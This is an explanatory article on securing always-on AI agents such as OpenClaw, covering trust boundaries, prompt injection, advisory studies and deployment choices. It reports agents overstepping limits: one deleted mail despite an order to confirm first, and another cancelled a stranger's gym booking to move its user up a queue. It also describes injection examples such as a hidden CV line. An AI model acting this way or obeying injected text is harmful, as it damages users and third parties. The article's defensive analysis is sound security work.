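# Security and access control for always-on AI agents

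## What an always-on agent is and what access it holds

An always-on agent, or persistent agent, is an AI system that runs continuously, keeps memory between tasks and acts through connected accounts and tools. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program that produces the answers in ChatGPT or Claude. An ordinary chatbot only returns text when someone types a question, while a persistent agent starts some of its work on a timer and can send mail, edit a calendar or run commands on a computer. It takes instructions through WhatsApp, Slack or a similar app. Its operator, the person or organisation that runs and configures the agent, grants its permissions.

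Models misread instructions, strangers send hostile messages, and thieves copy passwords. No known design prevents all of this, so much of the security work on persistent agents aims to limit the blast radius, which is everything an intruder could read, change or send after taking over one component.

### OpenClaw

Much of the public evidence about persistent agents comes from OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on a laptop, a home server or a rented cloud machine. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, used the project's version history to trace its later names: CLAWDIS, Clawdbot, Moltbot and finally OpenClaw. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, raised a trademark concern about "Clawdbot", and according to OpenClaw's own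 chronology, the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw on 30 January.

When Steinberger announced the final name, OpenClaw already had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like or want to follow, and its website had drawn two million visitors in a single week. The star count passed 200,000 within weeks, as Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu report in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). Stars measure interest rather than installations, but early users did have the program send e-mail, summarise inboxes, manage calendars and check in for flights, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*.

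In February 2026 OpenAI hired Steinberger. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, 2026). The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit, now employs a full-time team, and OpenAI is one of its major donors. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions at OpenClaw. Other companies also build on the code, including Microsoft for its Scout agents.

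Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026, under the official number 2026.8.1. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes including installation, memory, skills, automations and security. The release also added shared sessions, in which several people work with one agent. By OpenClaw's count, it contained over 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), roughly half of all the project had merged. Much of the published research examined releases from the first months of 2026, so any finding about OpenClaw needs a version or date attached.

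### The path of one message

In an everyday example from the announcement of version 2.0, a man sends his sibling an iMessage asking which iPad the sibling bought for their father. The sibling, who runs OpenClaw, tells the agent to find the answer and send it to him. Suppose the sibling gives this instruction through Telegram.

1. The message arrives through a channel, a messaging service through which people reach the agent. OpenClaw has a separate adapter for each channel. The adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted accounts and converts the message into a common internal format.

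2. The adapter passes the message to the gateway, the always-running process that receives messages, checks callers and routes work to the agent. One gateway per machine holds all the messaging connections, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. Control apps connect to it as well, and so do paired devices such as phones, which can offer their camera, screen recording and location. The gateway finds the session, meaning the running conversation to which the message belongs, and queues the work so that two runs do not collide.

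3. The runtime, the software wrapped around the model, assembles the context: all the text that the model will receive. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes a mixture of built-in instructions, text from skills and files from the agent's workspace. The earlier conversation goes in too.

4. The runtime sends the context to the model, which often runs on the servers of an outside provider. The model can only produce output, but that output may include a tool call. A tool is an action the runtime lets the model request, such as reading a file, sending mail or running a command. Here the model requests a search of the mailbox for the receipt.

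5. The runtime checks that the request fits the tool's expected format and then carries it out. To open the mailbox it presents a credential, a secret that proves identity to a service. The mail service checks the credential and returns the receipt. It has no view of the conversation that led to the search.

6. The receipt joins the context and the model runs again. This time it requests a second tool, which sends an iMessage to the brother. The loop continues until the model produces an answer instead of another tool call.

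7. The gateway delivers that answer to the Telegram chat, and the runtime saves a transcript. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, took apart an installation of OpenClaw as a forensic examiner would, and found these transcripts to be the richest single record of what the agent had done.

Skills, which enter at the third step, are installable packages of instructions, often with code, that teach the agent how to do a task. For example, a mail search tool performs the search, while a skill might explain which searches tend to find receipts. Suwansathit and colleagues note that the runtime treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions, so text by an unknown author can have the same authority as the operator's own.

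Memory reaches the model by the same route. OpenClaw keeps it in plain text files, according to its *Memory overview*. A file of preferences and a file of long-term facts load at the start of a session. Daily notes record ongoing details, and a background process called "dreaming" moves the useful parts into the long-term file.

Scheduled jobs let an agent act without an incoming message. OpenClaw's *Automation* describes, among other mechanisms, jobs that run at exact times and a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to check things like the inbox and calendar. Operators can also write standing orders, which are included in every session and give the agent permanent authority for a defined programme of work.

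For the iPad errand, the agent used a Telegram login, an account with a model provider, a searchable mailbox and the ability to send messages in the owner's name. It had all of this access before the errand and keeps it afterwards. The February 2026 version that Gruber and Hilgert examined stored the channel logins, the model provider's keys, the transcripts and the memory files in one hidden folder in the user's home directory.

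### Identity, permission and boundaries

Authentication establishes who is calling a service, and authorisation establishes what that caller may do. Software can get the first right and still omit the second. In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw agent which reported that an Australian gym-booking site made no authorisation checks on cancelling other people's reservations. The agent said it had tried this on the first person on a waiting list, which moved its user from fourth place to third. A correct login would not have prevented this, because the missing check was whether the booking belonged to the caller.

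Many services issue credentials as tokens, strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password. A token's scope is the set of actions and data it permits. One token might allow a program to read mail, and another to read, send and delete it. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The iPad errand needs permission to search mail and to send one message. Permission to delete mail would not help, and it would let a mistake or an intruder empty the mailbox.

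A trust boundary is a line at which software must check incoming requests or data because the other side may be hostile. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* draws one trust boundary around each gateway and expects everyone inside it to trust one another. Anyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority. If the operator lets a colleague into the chat, that colleague can ask for anything the agent can do, including things the colleague's own accounts don't allow. The document advises people who do not trust each other to run separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

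A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, processes and networks an agent's tools can reach. OpenClaw can run tool calls inside a container, an isolated environment with access only to the files and connections its configuration allows. Calls outside the container run on the host machine with full access to its files and processes, according to Suwansathit and colleagues. By default, OpenClaw also lets the agent run commands on the host without asking for approval. Its developers call this a deliberate choice for an installation with a single trusted operator.

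### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but that makes its model follow an outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction. Databases once had a similar flaw, which programmers learned to fix by marking user input so that the database could never run it as a command. Language models have no equivalent marking. They predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both the recruiter's request and the candidate's hidden line.

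The harm such a line can do depends on what the program can do. Long before language models, security engineers called this problem the confused deputy: a program with legitimate authority that someone else induces to use that authority on their behalf. Suppose an office printing program can open every file on a server, while each employee can open only their own. An employee asks it to print the payroll. If the program checks its own permissions instead of the employee's, it prints the payroll, even though nobody has stolen a password or broken into anything. The usual fix is to check each request against the permissions of the person who made it.

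That repair depends on knowing who made the request, which an agent often cannot reliably determine. During the iPad errand, the context holds words from the owner, the people who wrote its skills, the shop that issued the receipt and anyone else whose mail matched the search. When the model then requests a tool, nothing in the request reliably shows whose words prompted it. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the runtime cannot distinguish a tool call that an attacker induced from one the operator wanted. The mail service cannot distinguish them either, because it receives a valid credential in both cases.

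David C concludes that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies, a risk that designers can reduce but not remove. Researchers can make injection harder, for example by training models to prioritize their operators' instructions or by marking outside content as data. David C accepts that these methods make injection less likely but denies that they create a security boundary. On that view, it is sensible to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker controls the agent's tools directly.

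OpenClaw's developers similarly expect that someone will manipulate the model sooner or later. They therefore advise operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and only then to think about the model. In their experience, most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." They also close reports of prompt injection as needing no action unless the attack gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. This is a defensible rule for sorting bug reports, but it leaves much of the protection to the operator, because an agent that obeys a hostile email while staying within its permissions counts as working as designed.

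### What persistence adds

Chatbots are also vulnerable to prompt injection. When a chatbot has no tools, the result is a bad answer, which does harm only if a person acts on it. The attack usually ends when the user closes the window.

A persistent agent keeps its access after a conversation ends. Its credentials have to work at any hour, whether or not a task is running, so they stay on the machine or somewhere the machine can reach. A thief who copies a token can use it from another computer, without deceiving the model, until it expires or somebody revokes it.

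The agent also acts when nobody is watching, and a person who does notice a problem may be too far away to stop it. In February, Willison (2026) published the account of an OpenClaw user who had told the agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it rapidly delete mail from an inbox. Messages from the user's phone did not stop it, and the user had to run to the computer. The instruction to confirm was only text in the model's context and did not remove the agent's ability to delete mail. Runs can also last a long time, as OpenClaw's default limit is 48 hours for each attempt by a model to complete a run.

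An always-on agent also has memory, so an error can outlast the task that produced it. Suppose an agent misreads a thread and notes that a certain colleague may approve payments. Later sessions load the note as fact, even if nobody remembers where it came from. The developers of OpenClaw warn that memory "does not enforce policy" and tell operators to put hard limits in approval settings and sandboxes. OpenClaw keeps files of untrusted origin out of the automatic context and bars untrusted material from promotion to long-term memory. But the agent's own notes are eligible for promotion, so a note based on a misreading could pass the origin check that blocks a stranger's text.

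Changing memory also makes such an error hard to trace. The same request can produce different results on different days, and the version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert studied did not keep the exact context behind each decision. An investigator has to piece it together from transcripts, logs and files that may have changed since. Even rerunning the model with the complete inputs might not reproduce the error, because a model can act differently when given the same text again.

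## What the public record of failures shows

Few operators publish an investigation of their own agent, so outsiders learn about failures mostly from security advisories, bug reports and forum posts. A security advisory is a published notice of a flaw in a product, sometimes with an identifier in the public CVE list. OpenClaw received hundreds of advisories in the first months after it became well known, and three research groups have analysed them or the discussion around them. The groups studied the same program over much the same period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

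### Where the flaws were

Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 OpenClaw advisories, filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, by the part of the system where the unsafe operation took place.

| Part of the system | What it does | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Receives connections and checks callers | 121 |
| Messaging channels | Identify senders and pass on messages | 119 |
| Command policy | Decides which commands the agent may run | 77 |
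| Tool dispatch | Carries out the model's tool calls | 69 |
| Container boundary | Confines tools to the sandbox | 39 |
| Skills and plugins | Install and load outside packages | 28 |
| Model context | Holds the text that the model receives | 11 |
| Host system, model provider, links between agents | Connect the agent to its surroundings | 6 |

The gateway also had the largest number of serious flaws, with 7 advisories rated critical and 47 rated high. All the other parts communicate through it, so an intruder who controls the gateway can reach everything connected to it.

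The main finding is that OpenClaw had no single policy for deciding what to trust. Its developers had written a separate check at each call site, meaning each place where one piece of code calls another. For example, OpenClaw supported 15 messaging services, and the adapter for each had its own test of who was allowed to give orders. Thirteen early advisories describe the same mistake of recognising people by a name they could change. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check, written and audited once, would have prevented all thirteen.

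Separate checks also allow small flaws to be combined. The researchers found that three flaws, none rated critical, together opened a route from a model's tool call to commands on the host machine. Each component relied on an assumption that was reasonable in isolation, and no check covered the whole request. Fixing one component does little to address similar assumptions elsewhere.

This explanation rests mainly on early evidence because the paper's close readings of the code use a February snapshot of 190 advisories, although its totals cover all 470. The researchers also don't report whether a second person checked how they sorted the advisories.

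### What users and developers reported

Advisories leave out many problems that nobody reports as code flaws, such as a careless configuration or an unexpected bill. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) looked for these problems in more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, dated January to July 2026. They used two language models to pick out the posts about security. Both models selected 1,218 posts, and human reviewers kept 162 of them. The researchers also reviewed 358 issues with a security label in OpenClaw's code repository and kept 180. Two people assessed each item, and a third settled disagreements.

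They then matched the reports to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. One report could match several entries, so the 342 reports produced 521 matches. Access control accounted for 184 of these, or 35%. Another 96 concerned exposed data, 87 various kinds of injection, and 61 the execution of unsafe code. The remaining 93 involved stored secrets, network settings, runaway resource use and poor monitoring.

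Some incidents might never lead to an advisory. One user's agent got stuck in a retry loop overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Another user connected an agent to Discord and Telegram and found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

Nobody verified these accounts. Akhond and colleagues treat a match as evidence that a report describes a type of weakness, not as proof that an attacker could exploit it. They also warn that public posts over-represent visible failures and leave out many that happen inside companies.

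The study's filter may also have missed relevant posts. None of the 200 posts checked from those both models had rejected was relevant, but that result is still compatible with about 1.5% of rejected posts being relevant. At that rate, the study would have missed about 360 relevant posts among the roughly 24,000 it discarded, more than twice as many as it kept.

The comments under the Reddit posts contained 543 pieces of practical advice. Limiting the agent's access was the most common (27%), followed by isolating it from the rest of the computer (17%). These figures show what experienced users recommend, but the study did not test whether the advice works.

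### What automated tools can find

A builder can look for such flaws before release with a static analyser, which searches source code for dangerous patterns without running it. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two common analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL, on OpenClaw's past flaws.

The study began with the 602 advisories that OpenClaw had published by 15 May 2026. It excluded 130 whose fixes could not be recovered and 26 whose affected files contained no code the tools could scan. It paired each of the remaining 446 with the code from before the fix. The method in the appendix accounts for only 365 recovered fixes, and the paper does not explain where the others came from. Authorisation bypass was the most common weakness, with 77 advisories, which fits the prominence of access control in the Reddit and GitHub reports.

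The researchers wrote new detection rules using the 229 advisories from before April, then tested them on the 217 that came later. With their standard rules, Semgrep detected 21.7% of the later group and CodeQL 13.8%. Most standard rules target mistakes typical of web applications, and few apply to a program that loads skills or assembles prompts. Adding the new rules raised detection to 66.8% for Semgrep and 75.1% for CodeQL.

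These scores are generous, because any alert in a file that the fix later changed counted as a detection, even if the alert was about something else. The rules also produced many false alarms. On the June version of the full code, Semgrep with the new rules raised 3,473 alerts and CodeQL raised 3,756. A single reviewer inspected 25 alerts from each tool and found 3 in each set that matched the pattern the rule was meant to catch. At that rate, someone would have to read about eight alerts to find one match, and would still have to work out whether an attacker could use it.

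The new rules worked best on flaws with a recognisable form. Semgrep's standard rules found none of the 15 cases in which OpenClaw could follow a file link out of its permitted folder, while the expanded set found 13. Omissions were harder to detect, such as a missing entry in a list of forbidden commands. The code around the list looks normal, and a tool cannot find the gap unless its rules specify what belongs there. Even with the new rules, Semgrep found 6 of the 16 flaws of this type and CodeQL found 8. Static analysis can therefore help a reviewer decide where to look, but a clean scan is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

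### What an advisory count measures

Only 11 of the 470 advisories (2.3%) concern the model's context, where prompt injection occurs, even though prompt injection has no known complete fix.

This is largely because OpenClaw closes reports that show injection but no breach of a security boundary. It had published that rule by May 2026, close to the period the advisory studies cover. It also rejects reports that assume hostile users on one shared gateway, because it does not support that arrangement. The advisory count therefore largely omits the danger to operators who run such a gateway anyway.

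When an injection does cross a boundary, the advisory may describe the broken boundary as the flaw. OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, lists an example that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.4.23. A manipulated model with access to the gateway tool could make lasting changes to sensitive settings, including those for running commands. OpenClaw had relied on a hand-written list of protected settings, but the developers had added new settings without updating the list. They replaced it with a list of permitted changes and blocked all others. Injection was one way to exploit this flaw, but a table sorted by cause could reasonably put the flaw under authorisation.

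Injection is more prominent in the reports that Akhond and colleagues collected, at 16.7% of the matches. Their category also includes ordinary failures to validate input, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Reddit users mostly worried about prompt injection, while the GitHub issues more often described conventional coding errors.

Advisory counts also depend on how many people are looking for flaws. A coordinated audit produced 73 advisories between 31 January and 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, and 247 more by 15 April. Advisories probably increased in late February because the program was famous and attracted more researchers, who found flaws that were already there.

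Totals also depend on what is counted. The mistake about changeable names produced thirteen advisories because developers had repeated it in different adapters, whereas a serious design error in one place might produce only one. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) cites public trackers that listed just over 100 OpenClaw advisories and about ten CVE identifiers by April 2026. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories by the middle of that month.

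Advisories are still useful to a builder, since each describes a real mistake and often how to fix it. But an agent with fewer advisories than OpenClaw is not necessarily safer, because fewer people may have examined it or it may have stricter rules about what counts as a flaw.

### How many installations were exposed

News reports in early 2026 gave very different numbers of "exposed" OpenClaw installations. The word can refer to three conditions:

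- **Reachable:** a stranger's computer can connect to the installation over the internet.
- **Unauthenticated:** the installation accepts instructions without a password, token or other proof of identity.
- **Exploitable:** a known attack works against the installed version and its settings.

Most of the headline figures count reachable systems. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 21,639 on 31 January, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys searched for control pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed any page that already carried the name OpenClaw, which the project had adopted only the day before. Although reachable, most of the installations Censys found required a token for access.

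Bitsight, a security ratings company, scanned the internet daily from 27 January to 8 February. *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, by its researcher Cruz, reports more than 30,000 distinct installations. This running total includes installations that appeared only once. The scan covered only OpenClaw's standard port, so it missed installations on other ports.

Cruz also explained why a login page is only limited evidence that a gateway is secure. OpenClaw required a password or token for remote connections but accepted a single letter as either. Some owners forwarded outside traffic to the gateway through another program, which could make every visitor appear local and remove the login. Versions released before the final name change could, by design, run without authentication.

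SecurityScorecard, a competitor of Bitsight, soon reported more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet, according to the news story *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. The company blamed convenience, default settings and weak access controls. The total alone does not show how many of these installations lacked a login.

The later figures conflict even when they come from the same data supplier. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives 63,070 live installations for 31 March and describes a sharp fall since February. But Claw Times reported that Etay Maor of Cato Networks looked up the number on Censys during an interview at the RSAC 2026 security conference and got almost 500,000. Maor had seen 230,000 the week before.

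Broad search terms could account for some of this eightfold difference, because they can return pages that merely resemble OpenClaw or count one machine several times. For the lower figure, Censys identified machines from their responses and checked them on the day itself, so it is the better estimate of how many were online at one time. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a public list with more than 250,000 entries. Each entry has its own activity and authentication status, so the total is a poor guide to how many were running or open to anyone.

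Counting exploitable systems requires a narrower search. In *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), the security company Hunt.io looked for internet-facing installations affected by one flaw, CVE-2026-25253. Such a search comes closer to measuring danger, but its result goes out of date as owners install the fix and researchers find new flaws.

The scans show that tens of thousands of people or organisations made an agent's entry point reachable from the public internet. Some may have done so unintentionally. When installed directly on a computer, OpenClaw accepts only local connections, but according to OpenClaw's *Security*, its container images accept connections more widely by default. None of the headline totals is a count of agents that a stranger could take over. An agent missing from a scan is not necessarily safe either, since a hostile email can reach one that accepts no outside connections.

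### How far the OpenClaw record generalises

No comparable body of advisories appears to exist for another persistent agent. Li and colleagues compare the designs of eight agent frameworks, but not their histories of flaws. Zhang and colleagues expect many of their detection rules to work on similar programs, because those programs also assemble prompts, run tools and check permissions. They have not yet tried the rules on those programs.

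Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* argues that OpenClaw introduces no new category of risk, because unintended actions, stolen data and unvetted components threaten every system in which a model can act. This is plausible, since any program that opens files or runs commands can contain the weaknesses found in OpenClaw, but the argument does not show how often those weaknesses occur elsewhere.

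The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. In May 2026 Censys found 12,520 MCP servers on the public internet that required no credentials to connect, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). This figure is more informative than most of the OpenClaw totals because it counts only unauthenticated systems. But it covers tool servers rather than agents, and a server that offers only public information may not need a login.

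The types of mistake will probably carry over to other agents better than their proportions will. OpenClaw's 15 messaging adapters gave its developers many chances to get the same check wrong, and a company agent that people reach only through Slack would give its developers fewer. But that agent might serve hundreds of employees with different permissions, so mistakes about who may see what would be more serious than in an agent that serves one person at home.

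The proportions may not describe OpenClaw today either, because the two sets of advisories end in April and May 2026 and the Reddit posts end in July, all before the release of version 2.0.

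## Deciding whom to trust and where to run the agent

Before installing an agent, an operator chooses which accounts to connect, who may give it instructions and which machine it will run on. These choices determine much of the damage the agent could do, and they limit the damage even from flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Taking an inventory

Before installing the agent, the operator can write down who will be able to give it instructions, what it will read, which accounts and files it will have access to, and which of its actions can't be undone.

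People other than an agent's permitted senders may also be able to instruct it. OpenClaw treats anyone who can change the gateway's configuration files as a trusted operator, and its developers advise similar caution about anyone who can edit a skill folder. If those files are in a folder that syncs with other people's computers, everyone with access to that folder should be counted among the people who can instruct the agent.

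Many more people can put text in front of the model than have permission to instruct it. OpenClaw has separate settings for who may start a run and whose words the model may see. By default, if an approved colleague replies to a stranger's message in a group chat, the stranger's quoted words can reach the model too. Emails, web pages and attachments also bring in text from people who have never been in the chat.

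An agent can have access that nobody deliberately granted. By default, an OpenClaw agent has all the privileges of the user account that installed it, according to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). If the owner lets the agent use a browser that is already logged in to a bank, the agent can reach the bank account. The gateway may also be able to run commands on a paired Mac. The inventory should also include the model provider, because the runtime can send that provider messages, files and emails as context without the owner noticing.

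IMDA's examples of actions that need human approval are payments, running code in production systems, deleting critical data and sending messages on an organisation's behalf. An agent that can read secrets and send messages can do lasting harm without deleting anything, because disclosure can't be undone once an outsider has read a document.

A company may also find agents that employees installed on their own. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers advised companies to find out where OpenClaw was already running, which identities and permissions it had, and which inputs could influence its tools.

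### A worked example

Suppose an employee installs an AI agent on their everyday laptop and connects it to mail, a calendar, the team chat, a code repository (a shared store of a program's source code) and a shell, which runs text commands on the computer. The agent runs under the employee's user account, outside any sandbox and without approval prompts.

| Connection | Whose text can enter | What the agent can read | What it can change | What nobody can undo |
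|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail: read, send, delete | Anyone who knows the address | The whole mailbox | Send and delete mail as the employee | Sent mail, permanent deletions |
| Calendar: read, write | Anyone who can send an invitation | Meetings, guests, notes | Create, move and cancel meetings | Details sent to outside guests |
| Team chat: read, post | Everyone in the connected channels | Channel history | Post messages | Messages that colleagues have acted on |
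| Repository: read, write | Anyone who can comment or propose code | Private source code | Change the code | Faulty code that has reached customers |
| Shell | The author of any file or page the agent opens | Every file the employee can open | Those files and the programs on the laptop | Copied secrets, files without a backup |

The blast radius is what an outsider could do if they controlled the model's output and could make the agent request any tool call. Each row describes something the outsider could do, but shell access also lets them do more than the other rows describe. A shell command could read the hidden folder where the February version of OpenClaw kept its logins and keys. An outsider who copies a mail token can contact the mail service directly, bypassing any rule inside the agent's mail tool, such as one against deleting messages. Only the token's scope then limits what they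 can do with the mail service.

The laptop probably also holds browser sessions, work documents and keys to other systems. The employee meant to connect only five things, but the blast radius is everything their user account can open, plus every service with a usable login on the laptop.

Now suppose the employee removes the shell and replaces the mail token with a read-only one. The agent has no other tool for opening local files or controlling a browser.

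| What an outsider steering the model could do | Original setup | After both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole mailbox | Yes | Yes |
| Send or delete mail | Yes | No |
| Open other files and logins on the laptop | Yes | No |
| Change meetings and invite outsiders | Yes | Yes |
| Post in the team chat | Yes | Yes |
| Change code in the repository | Yes | Yes |

The changes prevent much of the destruction but less of the disclosure, because the agent can still send anything in the mailbox to an outside guest in a calendar invitation. Mailboxes also receive password-reset links, so the inventory should include every account whose password can be reset through the mailbox, even though nobody connected those accounts to the agent.

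Access to the repository can also let the agent run commands after the employee has removed its ability to run them directly. Many companies have a build system that automatically runs new code to test it. If it runs whatever the agent submits, the agent can still execute commands on the build system's machine. To prevent this, a person would have to approve each change before the build system runs it.

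Removing the shell tool gives little protection if an intruder takes over the gateway itself, which had more serious advisories than any other part of OpenClaw. That intruder can run code on the laptop without the shell tool and can read the stored tokens. The read-only mail token still helps, because the mail service enforces the read-only limit.

IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles over one that can do everything. In this example, a coding agent could use the shell and the repository on a machine with no access to mail, while a second agent handled mail and meetings elsewhere. A hostile email would reach only an agent that cannot run commands. The employee would lose some convenience, since neither agent alone could turn an emailed bug report into a code change.

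OpenClaw's developers also publish a restrictive starting configuration that keeps the gateway local and turns off commands, file access and scheduled jobs. The operator then turns tools back on for particular agents. The developers generally advise starting with the smallest access that works and widening it with experience.

### One trusted operator per gateway

OpenClaw is designed as a personal assistant with a single operator, so everyone who uses a gateway must trust one another. Some of its features can still look like barriers between users. A session identifier links a message to a conversation but does not prove that the sender is allowed to read that conversation. OpenClaw can keep each sender's conversation separate, which helps privacy, but all conversations use the same tools and credentials. Anyone with the gateway's shared password or token has full operator rights over its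 web interface, even if a request specifies fewer rights. Approval prompts help an operator catch unwanted commands, but the developers do not offer them as protection between hostile users.

In version 2.0, an administrator can let a colleague read a shared live session, suggest or draft messages, or participate fully, TechSpot reported. These levels control what the colleague can do in the conversation, but The Register noted that the feature has no security boundaries at the network or file system level.

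Suppose a payroll manager and an outside contractor share an agent that can open the company's salary file. The contractor asks for the file, and the agent opens it because its own account has permission. Giving each person a separate conversation would hide the manager's earlier questions from the contractor, but the contractor could still get the file through the agent.

Giving each of them a gateway helps, but if both gateways run under the same user account on one computer, a command from the contractor's agent can read the other gateway's folder, including its credentials. The gateways need separate user accounts or, better, separate machines. They also need different credentials, because if both present the same token to the file service, the service will give both the salary file. The service can refuse the contractor's gateway only if that gateway has a separate token, limited to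 the contractor's own documents.

A shared agent can still be reasonable for a team whose members trust one another and use it only for work. The developers recommend a dedicated machine, user account and browser profile that are not signed in to personal Apple, Google or password-manager accounts. Before connecting a new service, the team can check whether every member is already allowed to see and change everything the agent will reach there. If not, the agent will give some members access that the company hasn't granted them.

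### The dispute over defaults

OpenClaw deliberately lets the agent run commands without asking for approval, and there are good reasons for this. The owner could type the same commands, so the agent gains no power that its owner lacks. Frequent prompts would also stall an agent meant to work while the owner is away. Approvals give limited protection anyway, because OpenClaw cannot follow everything a command might load and run. The developers point operators who need a strong boundary to sandboxes and separate machines.

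Some other defaults are strict. As of July 2026, an OpenClaw gateway required a login and ignored unknown senders until the operator approved them. OpenClaw also has an audit command that checks for risky settings.

According to OpenClaw's own security guidance, words from people other than the trusted owner can reach the model. This weakens the argument for letting the agent run commands without an approval prompt, because the model may request a command that the owner has the right to run but did not choose.

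Microsoft's researchers called OpenClaw "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation". They argued that it combines code and text from outsiders in one loop that runs with valid credentials. An intrusion can also be hard to notice, because the intruder may use ordinary services and leave behind only a new scheduled job or an extra permission. For companies that still wanted to evaluate OpenClaw, Microsoft recommended a dedicated virtual machine or separate computer, accounts made for the agent, non-sensitive data, continuous monitoring and a plan for rebuilding the system.

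Microsoft has a commercial interest in its guidance, since it matches the recommended controls to its own products. But the case for isolating the agent does not depend on those products, and OpenClaw's developers accept much of it.

OpenClaw and Microsoft disagree mainly about who must arrange the isolation. OpenClaw leaves it to the operator, while Microsoft makes it a condition of running the program. Unprompted commands put little at risk on a spare computer with its own accounts and nothing private, but on the laptop in the worked example they expose almost everything the employee has.

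Version 2.0 of OpenClaw was easier to install, which made its default settings harder to defend. In January, one of the project's maintainers, known as Shadow, had warned that it was far too dangerous for anyone who could not run a command line. The Register's review in August found that the new version made the program accessible to more people without making it secure by default. Sandboxing was still off unless the operator enabled it, and OpenClaw did not encrypt the passwords and keys in its secret store.

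The same release also made improvements, which TechSpot says include credential requests that keep secrets out of the chat history and the model's context, and approvals that expire when an automation's behaviour changes. Unlike an optional sandbox, which protects only users who know they need one, these changes also protect users who never open the settings.

IMDA agrees that an assistant needs broad access to be useful, but it wants the owner to accept the risk deliberately, not because of default settings "that were overlooked". It recommends letting agents handle low-risk work alone while a person approves serious or irreversible actions. Where possible, software outside the prompt should enforce those approvals.

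The best argument for stricter defaults is that an expert who wants the agent to run commands without asking can turn that setting on once, while a beginner may not know the setting exists. Sandboxing by default would make some tasks fail at first, but a failed task is easier to notice and correct than a stolen credential.

### Running the agent or using a company's

With a company-run agent, the provider runs the machine and does much of the work of securing it. OpenAI launched agents called dots on 29 September 2026 for tasks such as scheduling meetings, arranging travel and writing code, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes how each dot has its own computer and works in the apps its user connects. OpenAI also runs a separate check before dots act.

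| | Self-hosted OpenClaw | OpenAI's Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the credentials | The operator, usually on the agent's machine | OpenAI's systems hold signed-in browser sessions, while a password manager can hold the passwords |
| Who installs security fixes | The operator | OpenAI |
| What the user can inspect | Source code, settings, memory files and transcripts | The settings and activity that OpenAI displays |
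| What a breach of the provider could expose | Text sent to the model provider | That text, plus the agent's memory, files and signed-in sessions |

Since 2 December, a dot can sign in to websites with a user's saved passwords once the user approves. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), OpenAI says the model does not see the password when the user has the password manager 1Password. The dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a browser. Notebookcheck pointed out, in an article about ChatGPT's cloud browser that predates Dots, that a stolen cookie can open an account without the password or a second login step. So even if the model does not see the password, OpenAI's computers still hold working access to the account.

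The cloud browser does reduce the damage a manipulated agent could do, because it has its own cookies and logins and does not touch the open tabs, saved passwords or sessions on the user's own device. If the employee in the worked example used a dot through that browser, a manipulated agent would not automatically get access to the files on the laptop.

Central updates also help people who would otherwise run outdated versions. IMDA reports that OpenClaw had released over 100 updates by 27 April 2026, or at least one every day and a half since its first publication. A self-hosting operator has to install these, while a company can update every user's agent at once. But the user has less control, since the company can also change how the agent works.

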